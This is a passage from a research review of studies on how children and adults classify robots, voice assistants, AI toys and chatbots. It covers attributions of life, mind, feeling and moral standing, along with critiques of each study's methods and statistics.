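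Household machines separate the cues in a different way. Flanagan and colleagues compared a Roomba, a robot vacuum that moves but doesn't talk; an Alexa smart speaker, which talks but doesn't move; and Nao, a small humanoid robot that does both. They showed 127 American children aged four to eleven a roughly twenty-second video of each machine. The children then rated what it could feel and do, and how bad it would be to mistreat it, on scales from 0 (no, or not bad at all) to 3 (a lot).

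The answers formed three clusters, covering experiences such as hunger and pain, mental abilities such as thinking, and moral treatment. On mental abilities, Nao averaged 1.19 and the Roomba 0.66. Alexa averaged 1.06, almost as high as Nao, although it has no body. On experiences, Nao averaged 0.83 and the Roomba 0.35, and Alexa did not differ significantly from the Roomba.

Children who said that a Roomba had feelings also tended to say that it could feel pain and get hungry. For Alexa, they associated feelings more with thinking and getting upset, and less with pain or hunger. This difference is some evidence against the idea that children put all such machines in one new category, since they should then expect the machines to have similar feelings.

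Scores for moral treatment barely varied, averaging 1.92 for Nao, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.84 for the Roomba. Children thought it was about as bad to hit or yell at the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner, as at Nao, a humanoid robot, though they thought the Roomba had much less of a mind. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that some children were thinking of the machines as somebody's property.

The researchers also asked children directly whether each machine was more like a computer or a person, on a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person). Nao averaged 2.08, Alexa 1.07 and the Roomba 0.95, all closer to the computer end. But the scale had no option for something that was neither, so it could not have shown whether children saw the machines as a new kind of thing. The experimenters had also introduced every machine, including the speaker, as "a robot", which may have made the three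 seem more alike.

### Does growing up with the machines matter?

If living with social machines leads people to form a new category, children with more experience of these machines should describe them differently. Bernstein and Crowley (2008), in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, looked for this difference among 60 children aged four to seven. They asked the children about the biology, psychology and intelligence of eight things, including people, cats, plants, computers and robots. Children with more experience of robots distinguished them from the other things by giving a distinctive pattern of answers about robots' minds.

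Bernstein (2006) explained the reasoning in her master's thesis, an earlier version of the study. Young children may assume that only living things can be intelligent. If so, a child's answer to "is it alive?" should predict her answer to "is it smart?", unless experience has taught her that something can be intelligent without being alive. As expected, Bernstein found that the two answers were related among children with little experience of robots and less closely related among those with more. The more experienced children also credited robots with more intelligence.

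In this sample, however, exposure to robots was related to age, and boys had more of it than girls. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore come from age or gender.

Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) carried out the most direct test so far in *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*. They surveyed 143 American children aged seven to eleven, the first generation to grow up with voice assistants. Each child saw a grid of pictures showing nine kinds of thing and, for each of fifteen attributes, ticked the things they thought had it. Five attributes concerned biology (such as growing), five intelligence (such as remembering) and five psychology (such as sensing how someone feels), so each thing got three scores from 0 to 5. The researchers used parents' reports to score each child's exposure to voice assistants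 from 0 to 7. A child got points, for example, for using a voice assistant several times a week or having one in their room.

Exposure had almost no relationship with the children's answers. It predicted how much psychology they saw in machines, but explained only about 3% of the variation between children. A child whose exposure was one standard deviation above average would be expected to tick about 0.12 more of the five psychological attributes for a typical machine. Exposure did not predict how much biology or intelligence the children saw in machines, or how much biology, intelligence or psychology they saw in people, cats and plants.

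Even that result may be due to chance, because Festerling and colleagues tested exposure against six outcomes and found one significant result. If exposure had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Data quality is another worry. The researchers recruited families through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and most of the parents had a university degree. They excluded 137 of the 280 responses for failing authenticity checks, for example by finishing too fast or giving two different ages for the child. Some careless answers probably remained, because the children left in the sample ticked an average of only 2.91 of the five intelligence attributes for humans, and few seven-year-olds would doubt that people can learn and remember things.

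Children with a less negative attitude to technology credited machines with more intelligence, but they also ticked more attributes for people, cats and plants. Festerling and colleagues take this as a sign that attitudes to technology also shape how children understand living things, but it is hard to see why disliking gadgets would make a child less likely to say that a cat needs food. Careless answering could also explain the pattern, since a child rushing through the survey might leave many boxes empty and agree with its complaints about technology. Random answers tend to hide weak relationships, so the real effect of exposure could be larger than 3%.

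The test could also miss a real effect of growing up with voice assistants. The median exposure score was 5 out of 7, so few of the children had little exposure. Even a child with no smart speaker at home sees them at friends' houses and on television. If the influence comes from the culture as a whole, it might change a whole generation but create little difference between children within it.

The results on exposure are inconsistent. Bernstein found that children with more experience saw more intelligence in robots. Festerling and colleagues found that experience was unrelated to children's judgments about intelligence and weakly related to their judgments about psychology. Flanagan and colleagues, who scored each child's experience with four types of device, found no significant effect on any of their measures. Festerling and colleagues suggest that the kind of exposure matters. Children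 who learn about robots often do so by building or programming them, which shows them the mechanism, whereas children who live with Alexa mostly talk to it. That is plausible, but none of these researchers compared the two kinds of experience directly.

### A voice assistant beside a computer

Festerling and colleagues' averages can also show which familiar things voice assistants most resemble in children's eyes. Treat the three scores as coordinates, so that each thing is a point in a space with axes for biology, intelligence and psychology. The straight-line distance between two things is then:

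distance = √[(difference in biology)² + (difference in intelligence)² + (difference in psychology)²]

Voice assistants and desktop computers, for example, differ by 0.08, 0.24 and 0.32, which gives a distance of √(0.0064 + 0.0576 + 0.1024) ≈ 0.41. The distances in the last column of the table were calculated for this report from the averages Festerling and colleagues published.

| | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology | Distance from voice assistants |
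|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Desktop computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 | 4.72 |

Children gave voice assistants the mixed profile that interests supporters of the new-category hypothesis, with a fair amount of intelligence, a little psychology and almost no biology. But they gave desktop computers nearly the same profile. The voice assistant's profile is about four times as far from a doll's as from a computer's, and more than eleven times as far from a human's. Talking may therefore have little to do with the profile. If these children had a separate category at all, it looks more like "smart machine" than "machine that talks to you", and it would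 include machines that were in homes long before Alexa.

Voice may still have some effect. Voice assistants differ most from computers on psychology, where they score 0.32 higher and where a voice would be expected to matter. The survey also used still pictures, and humanoid robots did not score significantly higher than voice assistants on psychology. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, Nao's advantage over Alexa appeared after children had watched Nao speak and gesture. And by 2020 many phones and computers had built-in voice assistants, so a child who ticked "can be intelligent or smart" for a smartphone may have been thinking of Siri.

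The distances also depend on which attributes the researchers chose. Cats score only 1.07 for intelligence, little more than half as much as voice assistants, but two of the five items were whether a thing can calculate and whether it would remember what someone had told it. Questions about finding food or hiding from a dog would have given a different ranking. These group averages also do not show whether any one child thought of voice assistants and computers as the same sort of thing.

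### What changes with age

Older children are generally less likely than younger ones to attribute biological properties, feelings or moral claims to machines. Beliefs about biology decline sooner than beliefs about feelings and moral claims. In Kim and colleagues' study, four- and five-year-olds credited Vex with far fewer biological properties than three-year-olds did. On fourteen moral questions about Robovie, the average score was 8.3 among nine-year-olds, 8.9 among twelve-year-olds and 5.6 among fifteen-year-olds.

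Flanagan and colleagues found a steadier decline, with ratings of the machines' mental abilities 0.16 points lower on the four-point scale for each additional year of age. At that rate, a typical four-year-old would rate Alexa at about 1.6 and an eleven-year-old at about 0.5. But age made no significant difference to whether the children said the machines were more like a computer or a person.

Intelligence is an exception to the general decline. Festerling and colleagues found that nine- to eleven-year-olds saw more intelligence in voice assistants than seven- and eight-year-olds did. Nautilus, a science magazine, described an MIT Media Lab project with children aged three to ten. Most of the older children thought the AI systems they interacted with might be smarter than them, while children under six were less sure.

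Flanagan and colleagues and Festerling and colleagues probably disagree less than they seem to, because they asked about different abilities. Flanagan and colleagues' "mental abilities" included thinking and knowing good from bad, whereas Festerling and colleagues asked about calculating, learning and remembering. An eleven-year-old can believe, without contradiction, that Alexa remembers everything but doesn't know right from wrong.

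As children get older, they also learn that programming limits a machine's choices. Flanagan and colleagues told children that someone had programmed each device to do just one thing, such as cleaning only the bedroom, and asked whether it could choose to do otherwise. Between 54% and 58% said yes for each machine, and the odds of saying so fell by 37% with each year of age. Children were more likely to say a machine had a choice when it caused harm. When Alexa said something that made a person cry, 79% thought it could have chosen not to. Children began to see only at about age ten that programming might leave a machine no way to avoid doing harm, although one seven-year-old had already reasoned that the Roomba "has to move no matter what".

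All these age differences come from comparing children of different ages at one time, so they don't show whether the cause is age or generation. The older children in Flanagan and colleagues' study were born before voice assistants became common. Even if the younger children kept seeing more of a mind in machines as they grew up, the study would still have found the same decline with age.

Studies that follow the same children as they grow up would help settle this. They would also help explain the weak link with exposure. Living with Alexa may lead a child to attribute more psychological traits to it, or a child who already thinks of Alexa as somebody may talk to it more. A study that measures both only once cannot show which came first.

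Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots*, questioned the same 21 children, aged six to ten, twice. The children spent an hour a week for nine weeks drawing, dancing, making music and acting with robots at a school in Virginia. Afterwards they had a more realistic idea of what robots can sense and do, and credited robots with only limited emotional and social abilities. But the program included lessons on what robots can and cannot do, some of which a Nao robot presented. The result shows that teaching can change children's ideas about robots within a few months, but not how those ideas develop when a child grows up with a voice assistant at home and nobody explains it.

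The nine-year-olds who met Robovie are now in their twenties. An interviewer could ask them the same questions again to find out whether those who thought it had feelings still do, and whether they think the chatbots they use today have feelings too.

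## How children classify chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT usually has no body, so a child can't watch it move or see someone put it in a closet. It can talk about almost anything, which Robovie could do only because researchers were secretly operating it. Many chatbots also remember what a user has told them. According to *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a 2026 article on early childhood, such systems seem continuous from one conversation to the next and make it harder to distinguish using a tool from dealing with somebody.

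Flanagan and colleagues compared Alexa with two robots, and their results hint that talking is enough to make a machine seem to think, but that it also needs a body to seem to feel. If so, children should believe that a chatbot can think but not feel. In the studies so far, children do attribute more thinking than feeling to chatbots, but how much feeling they attribute varies greatly from one chatbot to another.

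### A chatbot that children only watched

The plainest chatbot is the one in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study by Allison Langer and colleagues at Temple University. They told 37 American children aged six to ten about a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures. Over a video call, the children watched an experimenter type a request for a story about outer space and saw the story appear, but they never chatted with SmartBot themselves. They then answered eight yes-or-no questions about SmartBot and the same eight about Ms. Shelby, a human teacher. (In the study's main task, telling AI-made texts and pictures from human-made ones, the children were right 49% of the time and adults 59%.)

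Thirty-five of the 37 children said SmartBot was not alive. About half said it could think for itself (18), make decisions (18) and choose to do things (19), but eight said it had feelings. This pattern looks much like the one for robots and voice assistants.

A sample of 37 is large enough to show that most children like these think a chatbot is not alive. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true figures that would fit the data, runs from 82% to 99%. The sample is too small to show whether most of them believe a chatbot can think for itself, because the interval for that question runs from 33% to 64%. The children came mainly from white, well-off families around one small city.

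Langer and colleagues found no significant link between a child's age and how human SmartBot seemed, whereas older children usually see less of a mind in robots. They suggest that this decline may come later for a machine without a body. But their data fit anything from a fairly strong decline with age (a correlation of −0.48) to a slight increase (0.14), so they may well have missed the usual decline because their study was too small.

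The comparison with the teacher is harder to interpret because the children rated her agency surprisingly low for a human. Each score is the share of four questions that the children answered with "yes". SmartBot scored 0.43 for agency and Ms. Shelby 0.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question was whether she always gives correct information, and a sensible child would say no to that about anyone. But even if every child said no to it, they answered "yes" to only about 61% of the other three questions, which were about whether she could choose, decide and think for herself. Perhaps the questions seemed odd when asked about a teacher the children knew only from a story.

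The experience scores have a different problem, which is that one of the four questions was "Is the agent alive?" SmartBot scored 0.26 and Ms. Shelby 0.54. If every child said that Ms. Shelby was alive, her average on the other three questions (about feelings, taking offense and having friends) was 0.39, compared with 0.33 for SmartBot. Most of the gap could therefore come from children knowing that teachers are alive.

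### A chatbot with a face and a name

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) introduced 23 American children aged five and six to a much more sociable chatbot. Fluffo was an animated red panda running on GPT-4, the model behind an earlier version of ChatGPT. It greeted each child by name, and the researchers presented it as a character from the nearby mountains. Each child made up stories in three sessions, one with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. The children then answered yes-or-no questions about Fluffo's mental states and their parent's. The table shows the average number of "yes" answers to the five questions on each topic.

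| Topic | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions, such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo scored lower than the parents on every topic. The gap was smallest for knowing and largest for emotions, as the earlier studies would suggest, though the differences between the gaps fell just short of statistical significance. Surprisingly, the children said "yes" to about 71% of the questions about Fluffo's emotions, whereas only 22% of the children in the Temple study said that SmartBot had feelings.

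The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. The children who met Fluffo were younger, they talked to it themselves, and it had a face. They may also have been describing the red panda as a character rather than the software, as Clark and Fischer's depiction account would suggest. The questionnaire covered mental states, not whether Fluffo was alive or what kind of thing it was, so the answers don't show which the children meant. Some of the "yes" answers were also more or less correct. For example, some children said that Fluffo could hear, and its software did turn speech into text.

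Children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not take more turns in conversation with it and were no more likely to prefer it as a storytelling partner. The study included so few children that it could have missed all but a fairly strong link.

### What the brain measurements can show

During the storytelling, the children wore caps that shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface, which indicates how active each area is. Kim and colleagues were particularly interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in working out what others think and intend.

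Eighteen children produced usable recordings. The more a child thought Fluffo could perceive, the more active the right side of this area was when the child was alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68), and the less active it was when a parent joined in (−0.66). There was no such link when children told stories with only a parent. The researchers suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear works harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining confusing replies.

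The session with both partners always came last, however, so Fluffo was already familiar by then. The two correlations are also not fully independent, because the researchers measured activity in each session against the child's own average across all three. A child with above-average activity alone with Fluffo therefore had to be below average in at least one other session.

Even a solid result would reveal little about how the children classified Fluffo. A child might try to work out what Fluffo wants because she believes it has a mind, because she is following a story about an invented panda, or because its replies puzzle her. All three could plausibly engage the same area. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to record the same children with, for example, a cartoon panda and a chatbot that had no face or name.

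Kim and colleagues also found that children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo gave higher "scared" ratings at the end of the visit. But the average rating was only 1.27 on a scale starting at 1, and at most four of the 22 children who answered gave a rating above 1. That is too few to support much of a conclusion about eerie machines.

### Knowing that it is a machine and playing along

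Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind ChatGPT.) In eight of the studies, they identified what they call "dual consciousness", in which children know that a chatbot is a computer program but treat it as a social being. For example, a child may explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favorite color is. The reviewers consider this a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion.

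Their label covers two states of mind that have different implications for the new-category hypothesis. A child who asks about a favorite color may just be playing along, as the depiction account would predict. But in two of the studies, children described the chatbot as something people had made that could still think for itself. These children held a mixed belief about the machine, much like those who called Robovie intelligent but not living, and were not suspending disbelief.

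According to Jayathilake and Ma, dual consciousness is largely absent in children under about seven, who are also the most inclined to think of things as alive. They found no evidence that children this young recognize disclaimers such as "As an AI language model". If they are right, these children most need protection from the illusion that a chatbot is alive and are least able to see through it themselves.

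The evidence for this age difference is thin, though. The reviewers found the "made by people but able to think for itself" view among the youngest children as well as older ones. They also note that few studies included children under six. They counted each study towards every developmental stage it included, so a study of five- to eight-year-olds would count as evidence about preschoolers even if only the eight-year-olds had said anything relevant.

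The review is also relevant to Weisman's suggestion that researchers test whether people expect machines to have biological limits. Some children explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired or dead. A child who says that a silent chatbot has died may be joking or extending the game, but if the children meant these answers literally, they were applying everyday biology to a machine, which older children rarely do with robots.

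In *Tinker Tales* (2026), a study of a storytelling system, 40% of the children described AI as a computer, 30% as a friend and 30% as a robot. A child could think of AI as both a computer and a friend, because "friend" describes a relationship rather than a kind of object. When asked how AI works, 30% said it listens like a person, 20% said it changes words into numbers, and 30% didn't know. Seventy percent thought that people, rather than the AI, should fix AI's mistakes. All these figures are multiples of ten, which suggests that the group of children was very small.

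Older students also describe AI in human terms. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (2026), students compared generative AI to a friend, a brain and a psychologist, the last "because it analyzes what we tell it". Such comparisons show which features students notice, but a student can compare AI to a friend without classifying it as a person.

Most of this research comes from a few countries. Of the 35 studies in the review, 18 had first authors based in the United States, five in China and four in South Korea. The reviewers searched only for papers in English and warn that they may have missed cultural differences. The review therefore can't show whether children in animistic cultures find it easier to see a chatbot as something between living and nonliving, as Parviainen and Turja's argument about robots would suggest.

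### Talking toys

AI toys give the chatbot a body again. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, observed eight children aged six to eleven with three plush toys that run on large language models. The children began by asking the toys friendly questions such as "What is your name?" UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that the children were disappointed when a toy didn't react to having its toes tickled. The plush body had led them to expect a sense of touch, which children are unlikely to expect of a chatbot on a screen.

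The toys often couldn't handle harder questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. Dangol and colleagues interpret this partly as a way of testing what the toys could do. These reactions don't show how the children classified the toys. "Evil" is normally a judgment about a person, but throwing something in the ocean treats it as an object, and adults swear at printers without thinking of them as people. The eight children also belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they may have been more likely than other children to look for faults.

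Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, gave children much more control. At five American elementary schools, 76 children aged seven to nine created AI versions of their own toys. Each child uploaded a photo of a toy, chose its job, personality and rules, and talked to it. Severson and Carlson had argued that a robot's ready-made personality leaves little room for pretending. The children in this study could invent the personality, but the language model might still add details they had not chosen or omit details they had chosen.

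In conversation, the children most often tested the toy's identity and knowledge, but also its memory. When it didn't behave as they expected, they typically corrected it, persisted and tested it again. Few went back to change its settings. A child might treat a forgetful playmate the same way, while someone who thought of the toy purely as a machine might have gone straight to the settings. But replying may have been easier than changing the settings, so their choice is weak evidence about what they took the toy to be.

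### Turkle's warning

In an interview with Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, *What happens when AI becomes your friend?*, Sherry Turkle recalls describing early computers as a kind of "mind that was not quite a mind". In her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, she is much more alarmed about chatbots. Cooperman (2026), in an essay on the book also titled *Artificial Intimacy*, explains that Turkle sees naming a car as projecting personhood onto an object, but considers it a deception when a program says "I". Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people are "wired" to hear a first-person voice as human, and that children are most at risk.

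In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports a researcher's warning that AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects". The warning draws on interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone.

In the SmartBot study, 35 of 37 children said that the chatbot was not alive, which suggests that children in general still make this distinction. But those children were at least six and had only watched SmartBot work. A four-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening might answer differently, and short studies of mostly older children can't rule that out. Interviews with parents can show that some children are confused about this, but not how many are or whether chatbots made them more confused.

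A child who believes there is a person in the phone may still understand the difference between people and things. Voices in phones usually belong to people, so she may have reasonably but wrongly concluded that this one does too. Researchers could ask her whether the phone gets hungry and whether the person inside it does. If she says only the person does, she still distinguishes people from objects but has misidentified the speaker. If she says the phone itself gets hungry, Turkle's description would fit her better.

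Turkle's other main worry is that people who get used to a chatbot's constant approval start to find fault with friends and relatives who don't provide it. This doesn't depend on any mistake about what a chatbot is, since a twelve-year-old could know that it is only software and still come to think of her friends as hard work.

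## How adults classify chatbots

Adults have only partly stopped crediting machines with minds, though we would expect them to have stopped if children do so only because they are confused. Almost no adults say that a voice assistant is a person, and on average they credit ChatGPT with very little feeling. But many don't call such machines mere things either, and adults rate ChatGPT's intelligence fairly highly. How much these answers reveal about what adults believe depends on how researchers asked the questions.

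### Asking what kind of thing it is

The simplest method is to ask people. Etzrodt and Engesser (2021), in *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things*, surveyed 853 students and 435 staff at a German university, starting in late 2018. Each person watched four short clips of Alexa or Google Assistant answering questions, then rated the assistant on a scale from 1 (a thing) to 101 (a person).

| Rating | Meaning | Students | Staff |
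|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thing | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| 2–33 | A thing with some traits of a person | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 34–66 | A mixture of the two | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| 67–100 | A person with some traits of a thing | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 101 | A person | 0.2% | 0% |

Etzrodt and Engesser concluded that people see voice assistants as "personified things". That conclusion relies heavily on the second row, which includes anyone who rated an assistant 2 or 3. Someone who marks 3 on a scale that runs to 101 may just mean "a thing". The students' average, calculated to give extreme answers less weight, was about 14 for Google Assistant and 16 for Alexa.

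Like the computer-to-person scale that Flanagan and colleagues used with children, this one also had no place for something that is neither a thing nor a person. Adults with a separate category for talking machines would probably have chosen the middle, and so would adults who had no idea how to classify them.

To help tell these two groups apart, Etzrodt and Engesser asked people how sure they were. Most were quite sure, but students tended to be less confident the further their rating was from "thing" (a correlation of −0.54). Results for staff were similar. Someone with a settled third category should be as sure of it as other people are that Alexa is a thing, so many of the in-between ratings look more like doubt. A supporter of the new category could reply that these people knew what Alexa was but didn't know where to put it on a scale that left out the new category.

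Age, personality, ownership and previous use together explained only about 7% of the variation in the students' ratings. Adding their views of the assistant's behavior and mind, such as whether it was attentive or thought like them, raised this to 34%. People who see more of a mind in Alexa place it closer to a person, but a single survey can't show which belief came first. On Weisman's account, each belief could strengthen the other.

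In *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Alexa speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant, and interviewed each of them four times over three weeks. One woman called Alexa "a phantom friend", though she knew it wasn't a real person. Another would not call it a person or an object and said, "I think of it as that's Alexa."

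Pradhan and colleagues compare that last answer to the new-category hypothesis. But a week later the same woman said Alexa was "just an object" when it was doing nothing, and that she could think of it as a person when it answered her. If she had a special category for Alexa, it was for something that keeps changing between object and person. Clark and Fischer's depiction account explains this more simply, since her attention could be moving between the device and the character it depicts.

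Other participants changed their minds over the three weeks. One man first described Alexa as a companion but ended up calling it "a good object to have". A woman who had felt odd talking to a machine came to call it "an invisible friend". Seven people are too few to show which change is more common, but these shifts show that a single rating may not capture a lasting view.

Etzrodt and Engesser describe similar shifts in communication researcher Andrea Guzman's interviews about Siri. People treated Siri as a thing when their attention moved from the voice to the program. Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023), in *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, go further and treat a smart speaker's agency as something people grant and withdraw during an exchange. If they are right, some people may form a view of what Alexa is only when a researcher asks them.

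### What "some" consciousness means

These studies were about voice assistants. Most research on how adults see ChatGPT is instead about the mental capacities they attribute to it. In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT was conscious, in the sense of having experiences such as feelings and sensations (*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, 2024). Participants answered on a scale from 1, meaning that it clearly had no such experiences, to 100, meaning that it clearly did, and 67% chose a number above 1.

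The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* announced this result with the words "Most people say yes", and Live Science ran the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Both overstate the finding, because the 67% includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100, and a person can think there is some chance that AI is conscious without believing that it is.

The average rating was only about 26. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 and published more detail. This time 43% chose 1, and the median was 6, so at least half of the sample gave a rating of 6 or lower. The average was higher, at 21.5, because a minority gave much higher ratings. The average among people who chose a number above 1 was:

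(21.5 − 0.43 × 1) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 37

Even among people who gave ChatGPT some chance of being conscious, the average rating was below the middle of the scale. Some ratings reached 100, so a few people seem to believe that it is conscious.

Low ratings are also ambiguous because the scale combines how sure people are with how much consciousness they attribute to ChatGPT. A rating of 6 could come from someone almost certain that ChatGPT has no experiences, someone fairly sure that it has very faint ones, or someone who doesn't know what consciousness is and doesn't want to rule anything out.

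A yes-or-no question avoids some of this. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative American survey in which 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed at least one existing AI was. The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, so its question was a little different. Still, 10% is probably a better estimate than 67% of the share of people who believed ChatGPT could feel.

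Colombatto and colleagues also asked about twenty specific capacities. ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 on the ten that concerned intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 on the ten that concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. Like the children who judged SmartBot, these adults credited a chatbot with much more ability to think than to feel.

The figure of 59 may overstate how much of a mind they saw, because the intelligence items included memory and communication, words that also have everyday technical senses. A laptop, for example, has memory. Fear and happiness have no such sense, so the wording may explain part of the gap between 59 and 12.

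### Comparing AIs with ants, rocks and corporations

Ratings of AIs are easier to interpret when people also rate other things. Ladak and colleagues had 975 American adults rate fourteen AIs and twelve other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant, a cat, a toddler and a corporation. Each person rated thirteen of the 26, based on a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency (whether it can act morally or immorally) and moral patiency (whether others can wrong it). The AIs' ratings varied widely, as the table shows. Jennie is a robot puppy, and Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

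| | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Tesla self-driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

The three chatbots in the study, ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, ranked near the middle of the AIs on agency. ChatGPT's rating for experience was not significantly different from a rock's. Cicero's agency rating was not significantly different from a toddler's, which is less surprising given that the agency questions were about planning and self-control.

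Ladak and colleagues found that AIs differed from the other kinds of entity on agency, experience and moral patiency. On agency, AIs scored above the objects and the river, but no higher than a chicken, the lowest-rated animal. On moral patiency, nearly all scored above the objects, but all scored well below an ant. Ladak and colleagues say this fits the idea of a new ontological category, neither fully animate nor fully inanimate.

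The case is weaker for experience, since ChatGPT and several other AIs were statistically indistinguishable from a rock. Standing apart is also less notable than it sounds, because with this many participants, at least 90% of the differences between pairs of entities were statistically significant on every measure except experience, where 76% were. The river stood apart too, since people thought it had almost no mind but that how people treated it mattered a good deal.

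One reason to think people put AIs in several categories is that knowing something was an AI would not have helped much in predicting how people rated it. Their ratings of moral agency ranged from about the level of a crab for a Roomba to about the level of a chimpanzee for a self-driving car. The order of the AIs also changed from one measure to the next. People rated Jennie lowest of the AIs in agency but highest in experience. They rated Cicero highest in agency, but lower in moral agency than every other AI except the Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero.

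But a category can include very different things, as "animal" includes crabs and chimpanzees. The test is whether people have similar expectations of an AI they have never heard of. Ladak and colleagues couldn't test this because they told participants what each machine does. They said, for example, that Wysa offers "empathic" conversation and that Cicero uses "deceptive strategies". Participants who had never heard of either may have based their ratings on the description.

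The self-driving car's high score for moral agency also has a simpler explanation. One of the two questions was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Someone imagining a car running over a pedestrian might answer "very wrong" because the outcome is terrible, without thinking that the car had acted immorally. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions could not fully separate judgments about a machine from judgments about the people who own, operate or build it.

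People gave the corporation, like the AIs, more agency than experience and more moral agency than moral patiency, though the corporation's scores were higher throughout. People were therefore already familiar with something that can plan but can't feel before chatbots existed. This supports Weisman's doubts that social machines are exceptional. Chatbots might still belong to a new category, but this pattern of ratings can't be what makes it new.

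Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* that people credit animals with less consciousness than the evidence supports and chatbots with more, because people treat language and self-reflection as signs of a mind. They call this the "gate effect". Once a chatbot passes the gate by talking fluently, people readily suppose that it also feels something.

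They describe the credit that chatbots get as "high", but in one of their main sources, the survey by Colombatto and Fleming, the average was about 26 out of 100. They could still be right that people give chatbots too much credit relative to the scientific evidence, even though people give animals far more in absolute terms. Ladak and colleagues' results also fit the gate effect poorly. The AI with the most perceived experience was a robot puppy that doesn't talk, while ChatGPT, which does, scored about the same as a rock. A defender could reply that nobody in that study talked to ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rated it higher on both agency and experience after reading just three of its answers.

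### Belief, habit or pretence

People often treat chatbots more socially than their ratings would suggest. Some researchers take such behavior as a sign of what people really think, but Pradhan and colleagues found that it can mislead. All seven of their participants called Alexa "she" or "her" at times. One of them said "her" to a visitor because saying "Alexa" would have activated the speaker, but said "it" when describing how Alexa made her laugh. Pronouns would be even less informative in German, where the word for "lamp" is feminine and takes the same pronoun as a woman.

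Similarly, five of the seven said things like "please" and "thank you" to Alexa, and one explained that her mother had raised her to say thank you. Nass and his colleagues described this sort of habit.

The woman with the phantom friend, by contrast, was doing something close to pretending. She missed her family badly, and when Alexa spoke she would picture a relative's face and imagine her daughter-in-law was sitting there talking to her. She knew Alexa wasn't a real person and said of the phantom friend that "you have to make it". Pretending is supposed to fade in childhood, but it may last longer in lonely people, or adults may just be less willing to admit to it.

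People can also sincerely believe that a chatbot is conscious. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), he sought legal representation for it, and Google later ended his employment. Thanking a chatbot is weak evidence of belief because it involves no risk, whereas Lemoine took a serious risk for his belief. Few people are ever in a position to do that, so researchers can't easily test ordinary users' beliefs this way.

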